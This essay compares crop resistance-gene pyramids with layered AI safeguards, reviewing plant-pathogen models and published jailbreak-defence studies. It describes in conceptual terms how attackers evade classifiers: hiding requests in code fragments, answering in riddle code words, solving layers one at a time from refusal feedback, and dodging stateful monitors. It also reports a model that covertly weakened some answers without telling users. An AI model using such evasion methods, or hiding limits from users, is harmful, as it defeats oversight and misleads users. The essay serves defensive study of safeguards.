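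A double mutant then has to reach the resistant crop and survive there, which can take longer than acquiring the mutations. In the cereal rust model of Rimbaud and colleagues, the mutation rate was much higher, at 1 in 10,000, and double mutants appeared quickly, but they took 8.3 years on average to infect a pyramided plant and 20.7 years to become established on the resistant crop. They arose in susceptible fields, where they infected plants at a quarter of the normal rate, and few infections survived from one season to the next.

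Results varied widely around the average. In the middle 90% of runs, the pyramid lasted between 0.9 years and the full 50 years of the simulation. A farmer's pyramid could fail in the first season, and a single field trial would provide little evidence of how long pyramids typically last.

These models support the idea that adaptations with a fitness cost spread slowly. They do not test the prediction about two traits on the same plant, because the fitness cost applies on a different kind of host plant.

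### Varieties that serve as stepping stones

A pyramid loses much of its advantage if a neighbour grows a variety with only one of its genes. A strain that overcomes that gene can infect the variety at the full rate, and ordinary strains cannot compete with it there. Suppose this strain comes to produce 1 billion spores per generation on the neighbour's crop. Each spore needs only one more mutation to overcome the pyramid, so at the same mutation rate as before, about 100 double mutants would appear in every generation, whereas the first would take thousands of generations to appear without the neighbour's crop.

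Landscape simulations point to the same danger. Zaffaroni, Papaïx and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Single-Gene-Resistant and Pyramided Cultivars of Perennial Crops in Agricultural Landscapes*, conclude that growing single-gene and pyramided cultivars together undermines the benefits of pyramiding "in most production situations". French wine growers face this choice because they can plant vines with the mildew resistance *Rpv1* or *Rpv3* alone, or with both. Zaffaroni, Rimbaud and colleagues (2023), in *Epidemiological, evolutionary and economic outcomes*, simulated these choices and discussed possible planting plans with a cooperative whose members grow nearly 2,000 hectares of vines. They also stress that growing single-gene and pyramided vines in the same landscape puts durability at risk.

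Sexual reproduction can make single mutants more dangerous as stepping stones. If a strain that overcomes gene 1 mates with one that overcomes gene 2, about a quarter of their offspring can overcome both. In the downy mildew simulations by Zaffaroni and colleagues, sexual reproduction made double mutants more likely to establish when growers planted the two genes in separate varieties, because both kinds of single mutant were common. It made no such difference when growers planted only pyramids and susceptible vines, because single mutants were too rare to meet often.

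These results suggest that breeders should not release a gene on its own if they plan to use it in a pyramid, but they often build pyramids from genes already in varieties that farmers grow. Attackers might similarly use a weaker AI system as a stepping stone, though this is an inference.

### Fitness costs can be small

The calculations above depend on single mutants doing badly on susceptible plants. If they do not, pyramids lose much of their protection. Rimbaud, Papaïx and colleagues (2018), in *Mosaics, mixtures, rotations or pyramiding*, varied the fitness cost in 180,000 simulations of cereal rust. With a high mutation rate and no fitness cost, a strain that could overcome both resistance genes became established in almost every run.

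Poplar rust seems to have lost little or no fitness when it overcame a major resistance called R7. In 1982, growers across Europe began planting 'Beaupré', a poplar that R7 kept free of the rust for 12 years. The first strains that could overcome R7 appeared in Belgium in 1994 and spread throughout France in less than five years. They also replaced the older strains in poplar stands without R7, where the ability to overcome it gave no advantage.

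Maupetit, Fabre and colleagues (2020), in *Evolution of morphological but not aggressiveness‐related traits following a major resistance breakdown*, looked directly for a trade-off between overcoming the resistance and other attack traits. They compared 54 frozen strains, 18 from 1993, before the breakdown, and 18 each from 1994 and 1998. They placed single spores on 3,888 leaf discs from a poplar that all the strains can infect, then measured the infection rate, the time until new spores appeared, lesion size, the amount of fungus in the leaf and the number of spores released. None of these traits differed significantly between the three groups; only spore size had changed.

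The test on those leaves should have revealed a large loss of fitness, but it might have missed a small one because only about a quarter of the spores produced an infection and the experiment did not cover the rust's whole life cycle. The spread into stands without R7 is also weaker evidence than it first appears, because 'Beaupré' plantations could have released enough spores for the new strains to overrun neighbouring stands despite a modest disadvantage. Even with these doubts, the case shows that breeders cannot assume that a pathogen will lose much fitness by overcoming a resistance.

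High fitness penalties for adaptation can change the make-up of the pathogen population as well as slow its adaptation. In the model by Fabre and colleagues, a pathogen facing both resistant and susceptible varieties could split into two specialised strains if resistance lowered the chance of infection and adaptation carried a high fitness penalty. If resistance reduced only spore production, one strain always took over.

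### Adaptation in traits that the resistance does not target

A pathogen can make up for the effects of a resistance without overcoming it. *Quantitative resistance can lead to evolutionary changes in traits* considers a QTL that reduces the number of spores produced per square millimetre of lesion. The pathogen could adapt by overcoming the QTL, or it could grow larger lesions and produce more spores from each one.

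The paper first draws on greenhouse data for 12 strains of wheat leaf rust on up to five wheat varieties. On every variety, strains with larger lesions tended to produce more spores per lesion. The paper then models a pathogen that cannot overcome the QTL but can change its lesion size. In the model, the pathogen evolved larger lesions, which partly offset the QTL's effect and also made the pathogen more harmful on susceptible wheat. The QTL still worked on each square millimetre of lesion, but disease would have worsened in fields of both resistant and susceptible wheat.

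This is close to the reverse of a trade-off, because adapting to one variety also helped the pathogen on the other. The model's design made that result more likely, since the pathogen had no other way to adapt, and the greenhouse data compare existing strains, so they don't show that lesions grow larger over time. Still, the possibility is a reason to look beyond the two or three traits that a pyramid targets. A second QTL that limited lesion size might prevent this adaptation, but the pathogen could have others. Attackers might likewise compensate for an AI safeguard without defeating it, for example by asking more questions when only short answers get past an output check.

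Partial resistance may also increase damage when the pathogen adapts poorly. Soularue, Halkett and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative Resistance Deployment Can Strengthen Epidemics in Perennial Plants*, simulated a fungus spreading among 2,500 long-lived plants, such as trees or vines. In the main version of the model, each plant has 20 compartments and dies when the fungus infects them all. The model assumes a symmetrical trade-off, so any change that makes the fungus better at infecting resistant plants makes it equally worse at infecting susceptible ones.

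When resistance reduced the chance of infection by 60% or 89%, the fungus often evolved only a little and ended up poorly suited to both kinds of plant. Because it spread slowly through each plant, infected plants lived longer and could release spores for more years, and under some conditions more plants died than in a landscape with no resistance. Resistance that blocked nearly every infection did reduce the epidemic.

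The result depends on plants surviving for years with a partial infection. The effect is probably weaker in annual crops, which farmers harvest before a slow infection can build up for long. Even so, the result exposes a gap in the case for trade-offs, because in some cases the disease killed more plants even though a trade-off held back the pathogen's adaptation, as breeders would hope.

A resistance can also last because it gives little protection. In *Durable resistance or efficient disease control*, Rimbaud, Papaïx and colleagues (2023) simulated rust-resistance genes in wheat that become active only as the plant matures and may give only partial protection. Weak or late-acting genes put little selection pressure on the rust, so it was less likely to overcome them, but they did not protect the crop effectively. Stronger genes could fail quickly but might provide some protection in the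 meantime. A trial that measured only how long each gene lasted would therefore rank the least protective genes above more useful ones.

### Whether pyramids outlast mosaics and rotations

A breeder with two resistance genes can combine them in one variety (a pyramid) or put each in a separate variety. Farmers can grow the two single-gene varieties in different fields (a mosaic), mix them within a field, or alternate them from year to year (a rotation). Researchers disagree about whether a pyramid makes better use of the genes than these alternatives.

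*Pyramiding, alternating or mixing* reports the best direct experiment, which compared ways of using two major genes, *Me1* and *Me3*, against root-knot nematodes in pepper. Pyramids performed best on durability, efficiency and the effect on later crops, followed in each case by alternating the genes, mixing them, and using a single gene continuously. Pyramided plants also trapped nematodes and reduced the number in the soil by up to 90%, which may have left fewer that could adapt. However, this was a favourable case for pyramiding, because the two genes work in different ways and a nematode that overcomes one gains no advantage against the other.

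Many other studies have compared a pyramid only with a single gene. *Combining Selective Pressures to Enhance the Durability of Disease Resistance Genes* repeats the objection that a breeder could instead release one gene and keep the other in reserve, so a pyramid should have to outlast both genes used in turn. The pyramid in the first cereal rust model did, lasting an average of 20.7 years. A single gene lasted less than a year there, so two in succession would have lasted less than two years. The comparison could be much closer in the field, where some single genes last for decades.

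The 180,000 simulations by Rimbaud and colleagues compared all four strategies over 48 years. At a mutation rate of 1 in 10 million, the rust never overcame the pyramid, while the other strategies often lost one or both genes. At 1 in 10,000, the pyramid survived in 30% of runs. Mosaics, mixtures and rotations lost both genes within the first season in nearly every run.

The ranking changed when Rimbaud and colleagues measured how often a double mutant established itself. When the mutation rate was high and each mutation cut infection of susceptible plants by 75%, a double mutant became established in 49% of runs with pyramids and 41% with rotations, but in only 11% with mosaics and 9% with mixtures. The reason can be seen in the infection table. In a mosaic, a specialised strain already infects each single-gene variety at the full rate. A double mutant carries a mutation it doesn't need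 on either variety, so it infects both less well and loses to the specialists. In a landscape with pyramids, only the double mutant can infect the resistant crop.

With mosaics and mixtures, the most versatile strain can therefore stay rare while specialists overcome both resistance genes almost at once. A breeder who fears that stacking will select for a "super pathogen", a concern that *Durable Management of Plant Viruses* also raises, may accept this outcome, but a farmer who needs a healthy crop would probably prefer the pyramid. In the downy mildew simulations with the low mutation rate, pyramids reduced disease by up to 85%, compared with up to 50% for rotations, 32% for mixtures and 22% for mosaics.

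Differences in starting conditions explain much of the remaining disagreement. Pilet-Nayel and colleagues cite a model in which mosaics were at least as efficient and durable as pyramids. Rimbaud and colleagues point out that this model started with every adapted strain already present, whereas their own started with none. One of a pyramid's main advantages is that it delays the appearance of the double mutant, and it loses that advantage if the double mutant already exists.

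Once the rust had overcome every gene, rotations limited disease best, because each change of variety left the specialised strains without a suitable host. Rimbaud and colleagues suggest rotating different pyramids, provided pathogens have not already overcome the genes elsewhere.

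## The case that layered safeguards buy time

When a crop carries a pyramid of major resistance genes, a pathogen can need several mutations before any of them helps it, which can delay its adaptation for years. The best argument for stacking AI safeguards is similar. Even if every layer is imperfect, an attack that must get past all of them at once can succeed so rarely that most attackers run out of time, money or accounts first.

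### Independence, shared weakness and trade-off

Suppose three layers each let through 1 harmful attempt in 100. If they fail independently, the chance of passing all three is 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100, or 1 in 1,000,000. An attacker who makes 1,000 attempts a day would need almost three years on average to get one through.

If each of three layers wrongly blocks 1 harmless request in 1,000, together they wrongly block at most 3 in 1,000. An extra layer can divide attackers' success rate by 100 while wrongly blocking at most 1 more harmless request in 1,000.

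Two layers are independent if passing the first does not change the chance of passing the second. They share a weakness if passing the first makes passing the second more likely, and they impose a trade-off if it makes passing the second less likely. The table varies only the chance of passing the second layer after passing the first, and keeps the third layer independent.

| Relation between the first two layers | Chance of passing the second after the first | Chance of passing all three | Average time at 1,000 attempts a day |
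|---|---|---|---|
| Shared weakness | 1 in 2 | 1 in 20,000 | 20 days |
| Independence | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 2.7 years |
| Trade-off | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000,000 | 27 years |

In every row, each layer tested alone lets through 1 attempt in 100. Developers who test layers only one at a time can't tell which row describes their system, even though the first and last rows differ by a factor of 500.

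Layers can share a weakness even when different teams build them. Suppose two layers each pass 1.9% of harmful requests about cybersecurity and 0.1% of those about biology, and attackers send equal numbers of both. Each layer passes 1% on average, and within each subject the two fail independently. About 0.018% of requests get past both layers, 1.8 times the 0.01% expected from multiplying the averages, because both layers are weaker on cybersecurity.

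These definitions describe one set of attempts at one moment, whereas a trade-off in the crop model governs how the pathogen can change. A collection of jailbreaks might show a trade-off today, but attackers might find a method tomorrow that passes both layers, so the numbers are only a clue to durability. The calculation also assumes that attackers search blindly. An attacker who could solve each layer separately and keep each solution would need about 300 attempts instead of a million.

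Real misuse may also take many queries. If account monitoring catches 1 harmful query in 10 and the developer then bans the account, an attacker who needs 30 answers has about a 4% chance of getting them all from one account. A universal jailbreak that monitoring rarely detects would remove most of this protection, so developers concentrate on finding universal jailbreaks before attackers do.

### Two separate checks against one joint check

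Anthropic has published detailed tests of this kind. Its first Constitutional Classifiers checked prompts and answers separately. The company trained them on examples generated from a "constitution", a set of written rules on what the model may help with. Anthropic reports that they cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. Outsiders who tried to break the system for a reward found one universal jailbreak. The classifiers added 23.7% to computing costs.

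Later tests found a gap between the two checks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to exploit it. In a reconstruction attack, the attacker scatters pieces of a harmful question through harmless material, such as the functions of a computer program, and tells the model to put them together and answer. In an obfuscation attack, the model disguises its answer with metaphors, riddles or code words. The paper's example is a riddle about "winter's breath", which stands for hydrochloric acid, a meaning that a classifier can't recover from the answer alone.

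A metaphor like this can get past both checks because it disguises both the question and the answer, much like a single mutation that restores two pathogen traits.

Cunningham and colleagues use the name "exchange classifier" for the joint check that replaced these two. It keeps evaluating the answer alongside the prompt as the model writes. Testers tried to extract detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

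Testers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the separate classifiers and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, a little under half the rate. Four attacks on the separate classifiers got answers to all eight questions, and testers reported spending an average of 27 hours finding each. Only one attack on the exchange classifier got all eight answers, and it took 100 hours to find.

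Besides exposing code words, the joint view helps catch scattered fragments, which become recognisable once the model starts to reassemble them. It may also create a trade-off for attackers, because the model has to learn the code from somewhere, and a more elaborate disguise for the answer may require more revealing instructions in the prompt. The tests did not examine this inference.

An attacker could avoid that trade-off by writing in a cipher that the model can decode but the classifier can't. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* warns that a more capable model can be easier to attack in this way if its monitors are weaker.

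The comparison covers many queries but only 15 vulnerabilities. If the two systems had been equally hard to break and vulnerabilities had turned up at random, the exchange classifier would have had two or fewer of them about a quarter of the time. The exchange classifier also used a larger model to check answers than the older system did, which increased computation by half, and it protected a different version of Claude. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that the different version mattered much, but the larger checking model may have helped.

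One check that covered the whole conversation did better than two that each covered half. If the improvement is real, it counts against judging a defence by its number of layers.

### A cheaper cascade and a signal from inside the model

To use less computing, Cunningham and colleagues next ran two exchange classifiers in sequence. A small one screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious, about 10%, to a larger one that makes the decision. Together they used less than a fifth as much computing as the single exchange classifier.

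This arrangement, called a cascade, resembles layering, but an attack needs to evade only one of the two classifiers, because a request that the first doesn't flag never reaches the second. In a true stack, either layer can block a request, so an attack must evade both. If each classifier misses 1% of attacks independently, a cascade misses about 1 in 50 and a stack misses 1 in 10,000. Developers compensate by setting the first classifier to flag requests readily, since a false alarm there only sends the request to the second classifier.

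Testers found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries against the cascade, and no attack got fully detailed answers to all eight questions. According to a footnote, however, expert testers outside the reward programme did find universal jailbreaks for this system, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. A reward programme may therefore fail to find a universal jailbreak only because its participants lacked the skill, time or tools.

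The final system first checks the model's activations with a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to estimate whether the exchange is harmful. In training, the researchers averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens (words or pieces of words) so that a single odd token would not raise an alarm. The probe adds very little computation because the model has already computed the activations. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, Cunningham and colleagues estimate 377,000 operations per token for a probe, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

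The probe also makes different mistakes from separate classifiers. The researchers scored about 7,000 exchanges from earlier jailbreak testing with the probe and with two classifiers of different sizes. The two classifiers' scores agreed with each other more than the probe's agreed with the larger classifier's. Averaging the probe's score with the larger classifier's stopped substantially more attacks than either alone. This is probably because both classifiers process the text separately from the protected model, while the probe uses that model's own processing. A request in a code that a small classifier cannot decode may still be detectable in that processing, since the protected model has to decode the request to answer it.

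Lower agreement between the probe and the classifier does not make them independent, let alone mean that evading one makes the other harder to evade. The exchanges were also a fixed collection, so they can't show whether attackers could learn to fool both at once.

In the final system, the probe scores every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier. The decision then depends on both scores, with slightly more weight on the probe's. Over an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, testers found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, but no universal jailbreak.

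| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Test queries | Computing cost (separate classifiers = 100) | Refusals in ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 28 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Together, the three systems that read both sides of the conversation had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If they were no better than the separate classifiers, chance would produce a gap this large less than 5% of the time, so reading both sides probably helps. There were too few vulnerabilities to rank the three newer systems, and the researchers changed the questions and rewards partway through. The clearest gain is in efficiency, since the final system appears at least as robust as the first and uses 3.5%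 as much computation.

### Newer systems

Anthropic has since changed what happens when a classifier flags a request. When a request to Claude Fable 5 trips its cybersecurity classifiers, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, according to Anthropic's June 2026 system card. HEAL Security reports that outside testers found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours before release, and that a well-known jailbreaker claimed to have bypassed the safeguards within days. Anthropic denies that this was a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

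OpenAI expects that some universal jailbreaks will exist for any model of this kind, and aims to make attackers spend "considerable time and effort" to find them. Four outside firms found no universal jailbreaks for GPT-6 Astra that met OpenAI's criteria. The company's own automated searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and the company then worked to block them. One measured part of that search used about 200,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. That total doesn't show how much computing it takes to find a single jailbreak, and the searches had access to internal information that outsiders lack.

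OpenAI also strengthened the model's own refusals. It reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share getting past this layer fell from 41% to 8.5%. If the other layers were unchanged and independent, successful attacks would be about five times rarer. The real gain is probably smaller, because attackers had designed these prompts to beat earlier models.

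### Combining fifteen defences

Few researchers have tested combinations of defences systematically. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, started with 19 attacks and 15 defences that outsiders can add to a model without retraining it. Some defences screen the prompt, some rewrite it or add a safety reminder, and some screen the answer. Luo and Han grouped the attacks by type, gave every attack in a group the same number of queries, and chose five that worked well on undefended models. They then tested the defences on two older models, Vicuna and GPT-3.5.

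The most protective recommended combination uses two prompt screens, a safety reminder and three answer screens. It cut attack success by 97.4%, but made ordinary answers 9.2% worse on a standard quality measure and added about two seconds to each reply. Without the reminder and one answer screen, the combination cut attack success by 94.6%, lowered quality by 7.8% and added half a second. The lightest combination, two prompt screens, cut attack success by 86.7% and lowered quality by 9.6%, with no delay.

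These combinations also cut attack success by 85% to 100% on two newer small models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The two larger combinations blocked 7% to 8% of harmless prompts chosen because they sound dangerous. The lightest combination blocked 1.2%, and the undefended models refused none.

The results also allow a rough test of whether the defences fail independently. The table below shows how much attack success remained with each defence alone, how much should remain if failures are independent, and how much Luo and Han measured. Llama Guard, WildGuard and PromptGuard are models trained to spot harmful content or jailbreaks. The perplexity filter blocks text that looks statistically unnatural.

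| Combination | Each part alone | If independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard and WildGuard, on answers | 33.0% and 29.2% | 9.6% | 16.3% |
| PromptGuard and WildGuard, on prompts | 46.0% and 20.1% | 9.2% | 13.3% |
| Two prompt screens and two answer screens | 17.7% and 16.3% | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Perplexity filter and PromptGuard, on prompts | 80.8% and 46.0% | 37.2% | 30.4% |

The first three combinations let through more attacks than they would if their safeguards failed independently, which suggests that the safeguards share weaknesses. WildGuard alone cut attack success by about 70%, but it stopped only about half of the attacks that got past Llama Guard. That was still enough to make it worth adding.

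The perplexity filter and PromptGuard did better together than they would if their failures were independent, possibly because they catch different attacks. Some jailbreaks contain strings of near-gibberish, which a perplexity filter detects, while others are fluent stories or role-play. If making a prompt more natural also made PromptGuard more likely to catch it, the pair would impose a trade-off on attackers, but these results cannot show whether that happens.

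The comparison is crude because the percentages are averages over five attacks, and each attack gets several tries. Repeated tries make a combination look better than it is, because the try that beats one defence may not be the one that beats the other. This bias strengthens the evidence of shared weaknesses in the first three rows and weakens the hint of a trade-off in the last.

Luo and Han chose their attacks on undefended models and acknowledge that this may miss attacks aimed at particular defences. They did not redesign the attacks to beat each combination of defences, so CASCADE measures efficiency, much like a field trial that exposes a new pyramid to existing strains for one season.

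### How long experts need to find a universal jailbreak

The UK AI Security Institute has measured how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak, which is closer to a measure of durability. Its Frontier AI Trends Report compares two leading systems released six months apart. The first took 10 minutes to break and the second took more than 7 hours, roughly 40 times as long. Both tests concerned biological misuse, one of the areas companies defend most heavily.

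The Institute attributes the rise to extra layers of safeguards, including safety training and real-time monitoring, and to greater efforts to find and fix jailbreaks quickly. It has not published a comparison of the second system with and without those layers, so we don't know how much of the rise came from layering. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, explains that his team broke the first system with a public attack it already knew. Blocking that one attack could account for much of the rise, because the team would then have had to invent a new one. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes the change as an improvement between model generations, a broad conclusion to draw from two systems.

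A comparison within a single model is more informative, because differences in general ability cannot explain the result. Davies reports that his team needed about 5 hours to break one model's safeguards against biological misuse, but about 10 minutes to break those against other harmful requests. The Institute notes that some monitors cover only one kind of misuse, which fits the view that added layers slow attackers down. But companies may also train models more heavily to refuse biology requests, and subjects with fewer legitimate uses may be easier to defend.

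Expert hours are a rough measure, as Davies acknowledges. The Institute expects a novice to take far longer than its experts. Its testers also have advantages that real attackers lack. OpenAI gave them prototypes of its safeguards, let them read its monitors' reasoning and switched off some protections so they could study the others. But attackers who can share a universal jailbreak need to find it only once.

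The newest published times for developing a universal jailbreak do not show another rise. The Decoder reports that the UK AI Security Institute needed six hours to develop one for GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but the Institute could not verify the final version. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) also gives about six hours for what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot. The GPT-5.5 result concerns cybersecurity, so it does not show that progress on safeguards against biological misuse has stalled. Human hours may also become less informative, since the Institute announced an automated method in February 2026 that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

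Another measure is how much money it takes to find a jailbreak. In July 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard* tested 1,000 random combinations of known jailbreak techniques against several models. It estimated that finding a universal jailbreak this way cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and it found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Another 500 combinations chosen by an expert did not break those two models either. The paper recommends layered safeguards, but the models differ in many other ways, and the test excluded attacks that adapt to a model's responses.

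### What developers can do with the time

A longer search helps most when developers fix jailbreaks quickly. Suppose the developer fixes each universal jailbreak a day after the attacker finds it, and the attacker immediately starts a new search from scratch. If each search takes 10 minutes, the attacker has a working jailbreak more than 99% of the time. That share falls to 77% if each search takes 7 hours, and to 19% if each takes 100 hours.

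In this example, the 40-fold rise measured by the Institute would help fairly little by itself. But if the developer could fix each jailbreak in an hour, an attacker who needed 7 hours to find each one would have a working jailbreak only about 13% of the time. Real attackers may reuse part of an old jailbreak, and developers may take days to notice a new one, so attackers could have a working jailbreak much more often than this. Even so, the example suggests that layering and fast repair each help more when combined.

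The Institute argues more broadly that strong safeguards on the most capable systems can create an "adaptation buffer", a period in which society can prepare before a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available. It does not expect safeguards to prevent all misuse, because models with any given ability keep getting cheaper to build and some future versions will lack protection. The Institute estimated that in 2025 open models, whose safeguards users can remove, lagged leading closed models by four to eight months. That is roughly the longest delay that safeguards on a leading model could provide if open models kept catching up at the same pace.

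OpenAI is trying to use such a period to help defenders. In its tests, GPT-6 Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that involved building a proof-of-concept exploit under standard safeguards. With the special access OpenAI gives vetted security researchers, it completed 92%. This access lets researchers confirm which vulnerabilities are serious and fix them before most attackers have a tool as good.

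## The case that attackers defeat layers one at a time

If three independent layers each let through 1 in 100 attempts, an attacker who tries inputs at random needs about a million attempts to get past all three, but one who can work on each layer separately needs only about 300.

An attacker who can keep partial solutions needs far fewer attempts than one who guesses at random. Suppose the system's response shows which layer stopped each attempt, and the attacker can change one part of the attack without disturbing the others. After about 100 attempts, some version gets past the first layer. The attacker keeps the part that worked, then spends about 100 more attempts on the second layer and another 100 on the third. The attempts needed for each layer add up instead of multiplying. A fourth layer would raise the random attacker's total to 100 million attempts, but this attacker's only to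 400.

A safe with three dials has the same weakness if a burglar can feel each dial click into place. With 100 positions on each dial, the safe has 1,000,000 combinations, but the burglar has to try at most 300 positions.

The argument assumes that the attacker can tell how far each attempt got, that a working part of the attack keeps working when the rest changes, that the layers stay the same throughout the search, and that failed attempts bring no penalty. Developers can try to make each of these assumptions false.

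### When solving one layer undoes another

A trade-off would violate the assumption that solved parts stay solved. Suppose any change that gets past a new layer has a chance q of undoing the attacker's solution to each earlier layer, and the attacker discards any change that does. The expected number of attempts is then 100 for the first layer, 100 ÷ (1 − q) for the second and 100 ÷ (1 − q)² for the third.

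| Chance of undoing each solved layer | Expected attempts to pass all three |
|---|---|
| None | 300 |
| 1 in 2 | 700 |
| 9 in 10 | 11,100 |
| 99 in 100 | about 1,000,000 |

In the last row, a solved layer stays solved after a change only 1 time in 100, which is how often a random attempt would pass it. Earlier solutions therefore give the attacker no advantage, and the total returns to about a million. But a 1 in 2 chance of losing each solved layer raises the total only from 300 to 700. By this calculation, the conflict between layers must be severe to restore most of the protection expected from multiplying the failure rates.

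### Why visible progress helps an attacker

A pathogen with only one of the two mutations needed to overcome a pyramid of two resistance genes gains nothing from it, unless a neighbour grows a variety with only the corresponding gene. A refusal that identifies which layer blocked a request might help an attacker in the same way, because the attacker can then recognise a partial solution worth keeping. This is an inference from crops to AI, but researchers who study jailbreaks have also drawn on evolutionary theory.

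In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) describe the UK AI Security Institute's automated search for universal jailbreaks. The search beat Anthropic's and OpenAI's classifiers, and its only feedback was whether they flagged each query. Davies and colleagues analyse the search with a version of the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which implies that selection can raise the average success of a group of candidates only if some candidates do better than others.

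Suppose two of an attacker's ten candidates pass 60% of tests and the other eight pass 10%. The average is 20%, and keeping only the best two raises it to 60%. If all ten fail every test, the average stays at zero whichever two the attacker keeps. A classifier that blocks every early attempt is therefore hard to search against, even if a successful attack exists. The search by Davies and colleagues shows that an attacker can sometimes find enough variation to make progress, even without being told why a query failed.

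### How layers have held up against adapted attacks

McKenzie and colleagues built a set of safeguards that held a standard attack to 0% success on clearly harmful requests, but a staged attack reached 71%, and a version of it developed without access to the target reached 33%. The safeguards were small public models, so commercial ones may be harder to break. But the researchers set them strictly enough to refuse 15% of harmless requests, a rate few companies would accept in a product. They also report finding weaknesses in Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 by attacking one component at a time.

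McKenzie and colleagues' results contain a sign of interference between layers. The parts of the attack that defeated the classifiers sometimes made the model's answer less helpful or less relevant, so the staged attack did worse than the standard one when the researchers removed the safeguards. Even so, 71% of the requests succeeded. The researchers optimised each part separately and suggest that future versions could account for this interference.

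Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, adapted attacks to 12 published defences and exceeded 90% success against most of them, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. They tested each defence alone and gave the attacker plenty of computing power, so the results do not show how a stack would fare. The results do cast doubt on the per-layer rates that are multiplied to estimate how much a stack lets through. A layer that lets through 1% of existing attacks might let through 90% of attacks adapted to it, and three independent layers of that kind would together let through 73%.

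### Hiding which layer refused

Developers can withhold the feedback that lets an attacker work on one layer at a time. McKenzie and colleagues recommend making every refusal look alike, whether it came from a classifier or from the model itself, and running each query through all the layers even after one has flagged it, because a quick refusal suggests that an early layer was responsible. In the example with three layers, an attacker who saw only the final result would again need about a million attempts.

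Commercial systems often give users more information than this. Anthropic's developer guide *Refusals and fallback* says that when one of the company's classifiers refuses a request, the response names the policy area involved. According to another page of Anthropic's documentation, this label also distinguishes classifier blocks from the model's own refusals. This helps honest customers because they can often get an answer by sending the same request to another Claude model.

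Users can also lose trust in a company that keeps its safeguards secret. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the model deliberately gave weaker answers to some requests about developing frontier AI models, without telling users. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that the company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers and developers objected strongly, and a day after the release Anthropic agreed to make the limits visible. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes the company's explanation that visible safeguards "can be probed" and so have to be robust, whereas hidden ones can be narrower and produce few false alarms. Anthropic said that choosing hidden limits had been "the wrong tradeoff".

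The critics objected mainly to a model that held back in secret. A developer could avoid that problem by openly refusing the request with the same message, whichever layer blocked it. Some honest users would still not know whether to reword the request or try a different model.

Uniform refusals also do little against an attack that someone develops outside the real system. The version that reached 33% was developed on a stand-in set of safeguards, and it needs far fewer queries to the real system, so monitoring has less to detect. McKenzie and colleagues advise developers not to release their classifiers or closely related ones, and to make their classifiers as different as possible from models attackers can practise on.

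### Linking queries to detect a search

Someone who tries thousands of variations on one harmful request behaves unlike an ordinary user, but only a stateful classifier can detect the repetition. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) describes a monitor that groups related activity across accounts and sends only suspicious groups to a language model to examine. It caught cyberattacks spread over many accounts earlier than a comparable standard monitor did, and it added almost no delay for most traffic. Determined attackers could still hide evidence and complete part of their task.

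In November 2026, Sabolić, Basani and colleagues tested a version of this monitor against automated searches for jailbreaks (*Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*). Their version checks each query alone and also groups it with earlier queries of similar meaning. Once a group contains five different queries, a second model evaluates them together. If it classifies the group as an attack, the system refuses every later query in that group.

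The researchers ran two existing automated attacks on 35 harmful requests. The attacks succeeded on 77% and 80% of the requests against a stateless classifier, but on 0% and 9% against the stateful defence. The Price equation helps explain the drop. Once the system blocks a whole group, every new variation in that group fails, so the attacker can no longer tell which ones are better.

Sabolić and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to either avoid the grouping or mislead the model that judges groups, and success rates rose to between 97% and 100%.

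These rates are higher than the original attacks achieved against the stateless classifier alone. The defence refuses a query if either the classifier, which checks each query on its own, or the grouping check flags it, so the redesigned attacks must have passed the classifier on at least 97% of the requests. A trade-off would have had the opposite effect, making attacks adapted to the grouping do worse against the classifier. Sabolić and colleagues think the changes that defeated the grouping probably also made single queries less likely to look harmful. This resembles the case in the crop model where one mutation restores two pathogen traits and the second resistance adds no durability.

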